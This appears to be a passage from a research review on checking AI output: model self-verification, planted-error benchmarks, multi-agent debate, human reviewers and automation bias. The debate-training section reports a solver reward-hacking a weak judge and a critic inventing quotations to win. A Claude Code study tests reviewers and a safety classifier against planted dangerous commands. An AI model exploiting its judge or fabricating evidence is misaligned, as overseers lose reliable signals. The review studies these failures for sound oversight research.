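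Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of unrelated models. For recent reasoning models such as Qwen3, the gain from self-checking was negligible. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers that it or another model in its family had written. Better solvers were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from unrelated models.

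Shared blind spots would explain this pattern. Lu and colleagues suggest another explanation: reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check adds little. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers but only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Such phrases are poor evidence of effective checking, though, because most reflections leave the answer unchanged.

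The measure itself also favours checks on unrelated models. A check with s = 0.95 and a = 0.3 gains about 7 percentage points if 90% of the answers are right, but 26 points if only 50% are right, because there are more wrong answers to remove. When a strong model checks itself, most of the answers are already right, while the average over unrelated models includes many weaker ones. The higher false-accept rates show that this isn't the whole explanation, but they may be higher partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

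In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, switching to a judge from a different model family reduced joint misses only slightly. It is therefore reasonable to prefer an unrelated judge if it is equally accurate, but not if it is less accurate.

### What planted errors can and cannot show

By planting errors, a researcher can test a checker on the same solution with and without a flaw, so any difference in verdict must come from the edit. Natural errors rarely come in such matched pairs. A researcher can also plant enough flaws of one kind to measure how often the checker catches that kind. But catch rates on planted errors may not apply to the errors a checker encounters in actual use.

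Planted errors may be too easy to catch. A model that miscalculates a value usually uses it in later steps, so the rest of its solution agrees with the mistake. An error inserted into a finished solution can contradict the steps that follow, and a checker might notice the contradiction without understanding the mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues warn that artificial errors can also leave superficial traces that a model learns to recognise. Shihab and colleagues looked for such traces in 200 solutions and found that 98% kept the original style, but they had asked for every error to be placed exactly in the middle. AceMath-7B-RM's 2.0% false-accept rate also comes from artificially corrupted answers, so it may be low partly because those errors were easy to spot.

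Planted errors can also be stranger than natural ones. A model told to write a circular argument may produce one that no model would write while trying to solve the problem. The labels may also be wrong. PRMBench took its supposedly correct solutions from PRM800K, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of that dataset's labels are wrong.

The two benchmarks seem to measure different abilities. On ProcessBench, o1-mini scored 26 points higher than GPT-4o. On PRMBench it led by only 2, though its score there comes from a sample of 394 problems. Math-Shepherd did better than both RLHFlow PRMs on the natural errors in ProcessBench and worse than both on the planted errors in PRMBench.

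Collections of natural errors have their own bias, because someone has to find the errors first. Even among the Omni-MATH solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed ones, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones. The discarded solutions probably included many of the subtlest flaws, so catch rates on ProcessBench may be higher than they would be on all natural errors.

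### Judging work without an answer key

Most of these error rates come from models released in 2024 and 2025 and tasks where experts can establish the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested newer models as judges of AI safety research proposals, which experts often disagree about. The judge reads two proposals and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred. A judge that only appeared to evaluate the proposals would be right half of the time.

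Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with one researcher's preference between two proposals only 53% of the time, so the raw scores were too unreliable to use as labels. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. The test therefore covers unusually clear cases, but each label is still one person's opinion, and a model that disagrees with it may not be wrong.

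The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. The accuracy of the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Some verdicts depended on things unrelated to quality. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On 18 pairs written for the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

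These scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, and ability at other tasks was a poor guide to them. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about 10 points in either direction, so the test can't reliably rank the models. For the same reason, a score slightly below 50% would not mean that a model prefers worse proposals.

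## Controlled experiments on debate between models

Most models that judged AI safety proposals on their own did no better than chance. Supporters of debate hope it will help such judges, but the name covers two different procedures. In peer debate, which Du and colleagues introduced, models revise their answers until they agree or vote. In judged debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed, a model defends an answer against a critic before a judge, usually a weaker model or a person. Only peer debaters are told to reconsider their answers, so results for one procedure may not apply to the other.

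In peer debate, a model makes an empty concession when it switches to another model's answer without support. In judged debate, a critic makes one when it accepts a flawed solution without giving a reason, or drops an objection that nobody has answered. The judge can make a related mistake by accepting a debater's claim without checking it when a check was possible.

### Measuring empty concessions

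The simplest measure is how often a debater gives up a right answer during a disagreement. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) call this the negative agreement rate in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. But models also change right answers to wrong ones when they review their work alone, so some of these switches would have happened without the debate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore includes a control in which models reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer. Only switches above the rate in that control can be due to the debate.

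Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini read the transcripts and score each debater from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). This score is closer to the definition of an empty concession because it reflects whether the debater had its own reason. It still has weaknesses, because a model can write a reason after deciding to switch, and the score comes from another model judge.

Debaters' written statements of agreement are a poor substitute for either measure. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models changed their answers in only 4–5% of turns. When a model strongly agreed with a peer's objection, it always changed its answer if the peer was the same model or from the same family, but only 55% of the time if the peer was from another family.

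### Ten copies of one model

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared peer debate with two controls. Each team was ten copies of one small model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the first round, the copies answered separately. In the second and third, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, along with their stated confidence and shortened reasoning, and was warned that these might be wrong. The team's final answer was the most common one.

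In the first control, each copy received the same instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In the second, the copies read nine pieces of reasoning about unrelated problems. The tests were GSM-Hard (school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers) and MMLU-Hard (difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and accounting).

| Model and test | One copy, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated text | Revising alone |
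|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate did worse than revising alone in every row, though the differences for Llama could be chance. The first row comes from 1,017 questions and the others from only 100 each. The published margins of error appear to be calculated as if three runs on the same 100 questions were 300 separate questions, which would make them too narrow.

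The unrelated text serves as a placebo. Both groups get another attempt, a longer prompt and nine worked solutions in the same format, but only the debaters get arguments about the problem they are solving. If debate helps because of those arguments, it should beat the placebo. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, it did 4.4 points worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that the placebo may have had some effect, because a correct solution to another problem can demonstrate a useful method.

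The placebo also helps to explain Ministral's drop on GSM-Hard, where debate scored 28 points below revising alone. Unrelated text accounted for 17 of those points, so the long prompt, rather than peer pressure, probably caused much of the drop. Ministral's debaters abandoned 70% of their right answers, but they were moving to different answers rather than converging, since they agreed with each other less than copies that had revised alone (42% versus 55%).

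| Model and test | Right answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate | Final answers matching the earlier majority | Tokens per problem, debate | Tokens per problem, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73.4% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 10.7% | 26.5% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% | 58.4% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
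| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 12.9% | 18.9% | 85.5% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 14.8% | 17.7% | 80.5% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 21.4% | 15.8% | 70.2% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

The 85.5% is the share of all agents whose answer matches the majority's, as defined in the appendix to Bertalanič and Fortuna's paper. The paper describes it as the rate at which agents abandon their own reasoning to adopt the majority answer, but it also counts agents that held that answer from the start. On this test, 87.2% of Qwen's copies already agreed with their team's most common answer before the discussion began.

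Comparing final agreement across conditions gives a better estimate of the effect of peers. On MMLU-Hard, 90.1% of Qwen's copies agreed after debate and 81.7% after revising alone, a difference of about 8 points, compared with about 10 points on GSM-Hard. Peers had little effect on how often Qwen gave up right answers on GSM-Hard. It did so 6.9% of the time in debate, 6.2% when revising alone and 7.1% after unrelated text, so most of the losses in debate would probably have happened without peers.

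Bertalanič and Fortuna also argue that debate destroys knowledge. After debate, at least one of the ten Qwen copies had the right answer to 74.3% of the MMLU-Hard questions, compared with 87.7% when the copies revised alone. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a team that spreads its answers over four options will often include the right one by luck. After reading unrelated text, at least one member of Llama's teams had the right answer to 89.7% of questions, but the teams' voted answers were right only 43.7% of the time.

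Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone, mostly because each copy had to read the output of nine others. A single Qwen copy with a larger budget and an instruction to verify its work scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard using 619 tokens per question, while the debating team scored 60.7% using 17,401 tokens per question.

It is uncertain how far these results extend beyond models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no assigned roles. In a small follow-up with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, debate again did worse than revising alone (58.6% versus 63.0%). But debate did better with Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. Its score on 100 MMLU-Hard questions rose from 86% to 90% after debate and to 87% after revising alone, a difference of three answers.

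### How agreement spreads

A majority can become unanimous without new evidence. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), wrong unanimous answers were most often the answer that most agents had given at the start. The third agent often adopted an answer the other two shared, and few agents changed their answers in later rounds. When it does, its agreement adds little evidence that the answer is correct.

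Yao and colleagues studied larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, in debates between two or three agents. They took the disagreements in which at least one agent had the right answer and counted how many ended without the agents agreeing on that answer. With two Llama agents and commonsense questions, 86% did. That figure includes debates in which the agent with the right answer kept it but didn't persuade the other, so it doesn't measure how often agents gave up a right answer.

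Across the settings, debaters with higher echo scores also gave up right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. For judges who chose between the debaters' answers, the correlation between echoing and choosing wrongly was 0.64. These correlations don't establish that agreeableness causes the errors. For example, GPT-5-mini may be more likely to label a switch as an echo when the new answer is wrong.

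Yao and colleagues therefore also varied agreeableness directly, using system prompts with eight levels from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Two very agreeable debaters usually did worst, and the best pairs often combined an agreeable debater with an independent one. But the effects were small. For two Qwen debaters on the common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% over 45 combinations, which could easily be chance. The largest gap, on a harder test, was 5.9 points. Making the judge more or less agreeable hardly mattered. Either these prompts don't change how readily a model gives way, or giving way reduces accuracy less than the correlations suggest.

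Models can also converge when no answer is known to be right. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, had models with different specialisms propose, criticise and revise investment portfolios, then tested the portfolios on historical prices. In a five-round debate, four agents first proposed holding 10–50% of the portfolio in cash, and by the end all of them held 55–61%.

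The researchers call this sycophantic convergence, but all four agents ended up above the original range, and agents that merely gave way to each other would have settled within it. The critiques themselves may have pushed the agents up, since arguments for caution are hard to fault even when caution earns less. If so, the agents were conceding to real, if one-sided, arguments.

Preserving disagreement seemed to help. When two agents' portfolios became too similar, the researchers made the agents revise again, with a strict 10% limit on changes. Over 35 market scenarios, this raised the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, by 0.14 (p = 0.028). Gentler prompts had no measurable effect, and the benefit largely disappeared when a third agent joined. The result is only suggestive because the p-value is modest and the researchers tested many variants.

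### When discussion is neutral on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation of why peer debate may not help. In their model, each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. The agent gives each answer with probability equal to its belief in that answer. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer.

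Suppose an agent's weights add up to A and its belief in the right answer is p, so the right answer has weight p·A. The agent then reads n answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer is also p. On average, n·p of those answers are right, so its expected new belief is

(p·A + n·p) / (A + n) = p

This makes the belief a martingale. For instance, an agent with weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6. If it reads five answers and four are right, its belief rises to 0.7. If only two are right, its belief falls to 0.5. Averaged over many debates, the belief stays at 0.6.

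The result assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, though Choi and colleagues also prove a version for groups of unequal agents. It depends mostly on a second assumption, that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. The theorem can't establish that real debaters behave this way.

Under the same assumptions, debate can be worse than a simple vote. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a question with two options, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they discuss the question until they are unanimous and the average agent is still right 60% of the time, their vote is right only 60% of the time, because all five votes are the same. If every agent instead copied the initial majority, the average agent's accuracy would rise from 60% to 68% without anyone weighing an argument, and the vote would still be right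 68% of the time.

Choi and colleagues tested this with five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. A vote before any debate was right 76.9% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 72.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The best forms of debate reached 73.8% and 69.9%. They describe the average agent's accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, as the theoretical model predicts. On arithmetic, though, discussion seems to have hurt the Qwen team, whose voted accuracy fell from 99% to 76% after two rounds and 67% after three, below the 81% of a single agent.

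When the researchers used the answer key to stop agents from changing right answers, average accuracy after five rounds of debate was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% otherwise. This version can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answers already. A practical version, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority, beat ordinary debate but fell slightly short of a plain vote.

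### Opposed debaters before a judge

The case for debate rests mainly on the version with a judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weaker effects or none when a weak judge had all the information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that some of the early gains came from revealing hidden evidence, not from better checking.

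They therefore ran a test in which nothing was hidden. A strong model solved a coding or logic problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the debate condition, a critic also read the solution and could agree or disagree. The gain below is the change in the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

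| Debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

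In the three successful pairs, the critic mostly helped the judge reject wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected correct ones about as often as before. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain was 7.3 points. Rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference.

In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge stopped checking much of the work once it could rely on a critic's opinion. The critics in those pairs were also no better than their judges at spotting wrong solutions, so even a careful judge would have gained little from them. The experiment had only five pairs, and the two problems always occurred together, so the results don't show how much each one mattered.

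People may benefit from debate more consistently than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite claims about unfamiliar technologies. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but didn't improve after they questioned a single model that argued for one side.

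Among model judges with no assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop could be due to chance.

Training changes how debaters behave. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions. The solver earned a reward of r and the critic earned 1 − r, so the critic gained only when the judge viewed the solution less favorably.

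Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it was more useful in keeping accuracy from collapsing afterwards.

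The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The reward had discouraged justified concessions along with empty ones. If a critic objects to everything, the fact that it objects is no evidence of an error, and only the content of its objections can help the judge. Some of this critic's objections pointed out steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

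When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. When the solver was allowed to reply, accuracy returned almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues now expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also note that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions improved while the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

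### When conceding is the right response

A debater should sometimes change its answer even without hearing an argument. Suppose that five debaters are each independently right 60% of the time on a question with two options. If the other four all disagree with one debater, its answer has only about a 23% chance of being right, and it should switch. Repeating the four answers in the next round adds no new information, and if some of the four copied the others, their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent answers would be. Copies of one model also tend to make the same errors, which weakens the evidence further.

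Comparing how often debaters give way to right answers and to wrong ones can separate good concessions from empty ones, but only if the opposing majority is the same size in both cases. On GSM-Hard, Qwen debaters corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones. This could reflect good judgement, but a debater that always follows the majority would show the same pattern if majorities are usually right.

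Carro and colleagues come close to this comparison in a further experiment, where panels of model judges discussed a debate after reading it. They used prompts to give each judge a true or false belief about the topic, and controlled which side had the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in being right switched sides 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in being wrong switched 17.7% of the time. In seven-judge panels that mixed different models, judges in the minority switched 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% when they were wrong. The mixed panels seem to have responded to something besides the size of the majority. The prompts complicate this interpretation, because a judge that keeps a false belief may simply be following its instructions.

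Even with equal majorities, a debater may recognise a right answer without considering the reasoning. A stricter test would keep the peers' answers and change only their arguments. Substituting unrelated text doesn't do this because it removes the answers too. One group of debaters could see the peers' answers and full arguments, a second only the answers, and a third the same answers with an error planted in each argument. If the first two groups switch equally often, the arguments made no difference. If the third group switches as often as the first, the debaters aren't checking the arguments, though they may be responding to them.

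## Experiments with human reviewers

A person often gives the final approval to a piece of work, no matter how many models have checked it. Researchers can test that person with planted errors, much as they test a model judge.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with human reviewers. Claude Code is a coding agent that, in manual mode, asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command (approving it ran nothing harmful). Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated classifier, which decides whether an action may go ahead without asking the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

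The testers would have added little as a backup to the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that it allowed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who met it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. The drop may reflect habit or fatigue, but the testers who had already got through 50 prompts may also have been clicking faster all along.

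A low catch rate doesn't by itself make a check performative. It also matters how often the testers refused harmless commands, which Anthropic doesn't report. If they refused about 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse permission prompts in general, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was safe by about 1.12 (0.97/0.864). After 50 prompts, the factor would be 1.02, so an approval would provide almost no evidence that a command was safe.

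There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to real work. The testers used an environment built for the study, where a destructive command threatened nothing of their own, so approving it wasn't necessarily careless. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. Because each tester saw only one planted item, the result also can't show whether a few testers would have caught nearly everything or all of them would have caught errors occasionally. In the first case, an employer could solve the problem by choosing better reviewers. Finally, Anthropic published the result to justify making the classifier the default, and that classifier exists to block blatantly dangerous commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

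### Automation bias before and after language models

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation long before anyone used language models. Autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because crews became complacent, and Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes the same problem in hospitals. In one study, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *Augmentation or erosion* recounts a mammogram study in which the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category.

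Training people about AI doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Because only three of the six recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about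 twice as large.

Trials like this one can't show how much harm AI does in practice, because an AI that is wrong in half of its cases would be a poor product. *Augmentation or erosion* makes a similar point and notes that AI assistance has increased detection in mammography screening. But if AI errors are much rarer in practice, physicians may miss a larger share of them than they did in the trial, because people are worse at finding rare errors.

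### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Reviewers can also examine a wrong answer closely and end up more convinced of it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers picked questions that participants were unlikely to know about, and each person's set included exactly one that GPT-3.5 had previously answered wrong. Participants made a guess, questioned the model freely, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model's was 75%, so they would have done better by accepting its answer every time.

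There were 192 wrong model answers, one per participant, and participants ended up right on 72 of them. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. So participants did real and successful checking on about a fifth of the wrong answers. The published figures also imply that participants ended up agreeing with about 82% of the model's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, since they were only about 1.3 times as likely to agree with a right answer as with a wrong one.

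Half of the participants had also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, though this result came from an exploratory analysis. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no reliable overall benefit.

The participants in that study had spent about seven minutes per question and couldn't look anything up. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 more committed freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated an initial view, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list GPT-4 had written of things to look up to check its answer. The list didn't help, as freelancers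 who received it scored 73% and those who didn't scored 74%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to guide a non-expert's research productively.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that finding support for any claim in an answer made people trust its conclusion. For example, a legal answer might quote a real rule and then misapply it. Someone who finds the rule online has confirmed that it exists but hasn't checked whether the answer applies it correctly.

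Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them, at 87.5% and 89.6%, beat all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored below 60%. Scores in the group that saw only GPT-4's answer had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If each person had independently had a 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. Most people in that group were probably giving GPT-4's answers, which would explain why their scores were so close. The group of ten was small and not randomly assigned, but its results raise the possibility that showing reviewers an answer holds back the best of them.

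These results are less encouraging than those of an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), where people who questioned a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the original advantage may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy requires no ability to spot a model's errors, and it is less useful as models become more knowledgeable.

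### An AI that gets steadily worse

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised trial in *npj Digital Medicine* (November 2026) that tested whether reviewers notice that a system is failing. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

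In the final block every AI suggestion was wrong, so the physicians could only be right by overruling it. They caught more than half of the errors, far more than Anthropic's testers did, though Neely stresses that they didn't reliably override the AI. It's hard to say how good this is without knowing how they would have done on the same recordings alone. If they were choosing between only two categories, guessing would have scored 50%.

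It seems more worrying that many physicians repeatedly overruled the AI without concluding that it was broken. A reviewer who decides one case at a time may never add up the disagreements, but an organisation that logs them across all its reviewers could. According to Neely, the trial's researchers favour monitoring at that level. They call their evidence initial. It covers one diagnostic skill, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and real systems rarely fail as abruptly as the AI in the trial did.

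### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One group in the heart-sound trial had to form its own view before seeing the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. It didn't help, as this group scored 52% in the final block, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

Earlier results for cognitive forcing were better. *AI Watchdog* describes it as more reliable than explanations at reducing automation bias in one-off decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested it on 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right suggestion 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with a simple explanation picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. Under forcing designs, such as having to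 wait for the suggestion, people picked it 27% of the time. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

Over all questions, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). This implies that forcing also made people reject some good advice. By a rough calculation, they followed right suggestions about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, and wrong suggestions 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without it. Acceptance became better evidence that a suggestion was right, as the ratio of these two rates rose from about 1.1 to 1.4, but accuracy barely improved.

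Forcing has failed elsewhere too. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, reports that three forcing methods failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The meal study showed a hint of the same pattern, since forcing significantly improved the complete decision (the ingredient and its replacement) only for people who enjoy such thinking.

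These results may differ because forcing makes people rely on their own judgement, so it can help only if that judgement is good. In the meal study, people's judgement was much better than the AI's wrong suggestions. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the researchers had deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, so the physicians' first impressions may also have been wrong, and committing to them could have made things worse. This explanation is a guess, and with so few physicians, the 13-point gap may be partly due to chance.

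### Explanations, warnings and second opinions

A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the task. A reviewer can quickly verify an explanation that points to one line in a document, but checking a page of argument may take longer than doing the work again.

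*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology study, had a more positive result. Physicians were better able to identify and correct a model's errors when it explained the reasoning behind its diagnosis. The explanations may have helped because radiologists can compare each step with the image.

The effect of a warning may depend on its wording. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave people the same information about an AI's mistakes as either an accuracy rate or a risk of error. The AI influenced people's decisions less when the wording emphasised the risk of error.

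*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, again planted errors in three of six ChatGPT recommendations. The treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark as a general warning, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the control group, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

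The traffic light showed the average rating from three other language models, so it gave physicians the result of an additional check as well as a reminder to pay attention. Some of the improvement may come from physicians following the light. If so, the method is less reliable on errors that the models all tend to miss, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make physicians less careful than no light at all.

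### Why people miss rare errors

The incentive model showed that a reviewer may sensibly stop reading when flaws are very rare. But people also miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, even when they are looking for them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer in laboratory searches can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. In a simulated baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

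The main cause seems to be a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target, and not a loss of the ability to see it. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose that each item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. For sound items this impression averages 0, for flawed ones it averages 2, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects anything above a threshold. If a share f of the items is flawed and the reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best threshold is

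1 + ½ × ln((1 − f) / f)

| Share of items flawed | Best threshold | Catch rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 17% | 0.2% |

The reviewer in this example is equally perceptive in all three rows but still misses five out of six flaws when flaws are rare. The only fault in its reasoning is that it treats a missed flaw as no worse than a false alarm. The threshold for flagging a flaw should be lower when missing one does far more harm than a false alarm.

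*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that showing people a recommendation lowered their threshold for giving a positive answer, even though their accuracy was no different from that of people who worked from hypotheses instead.

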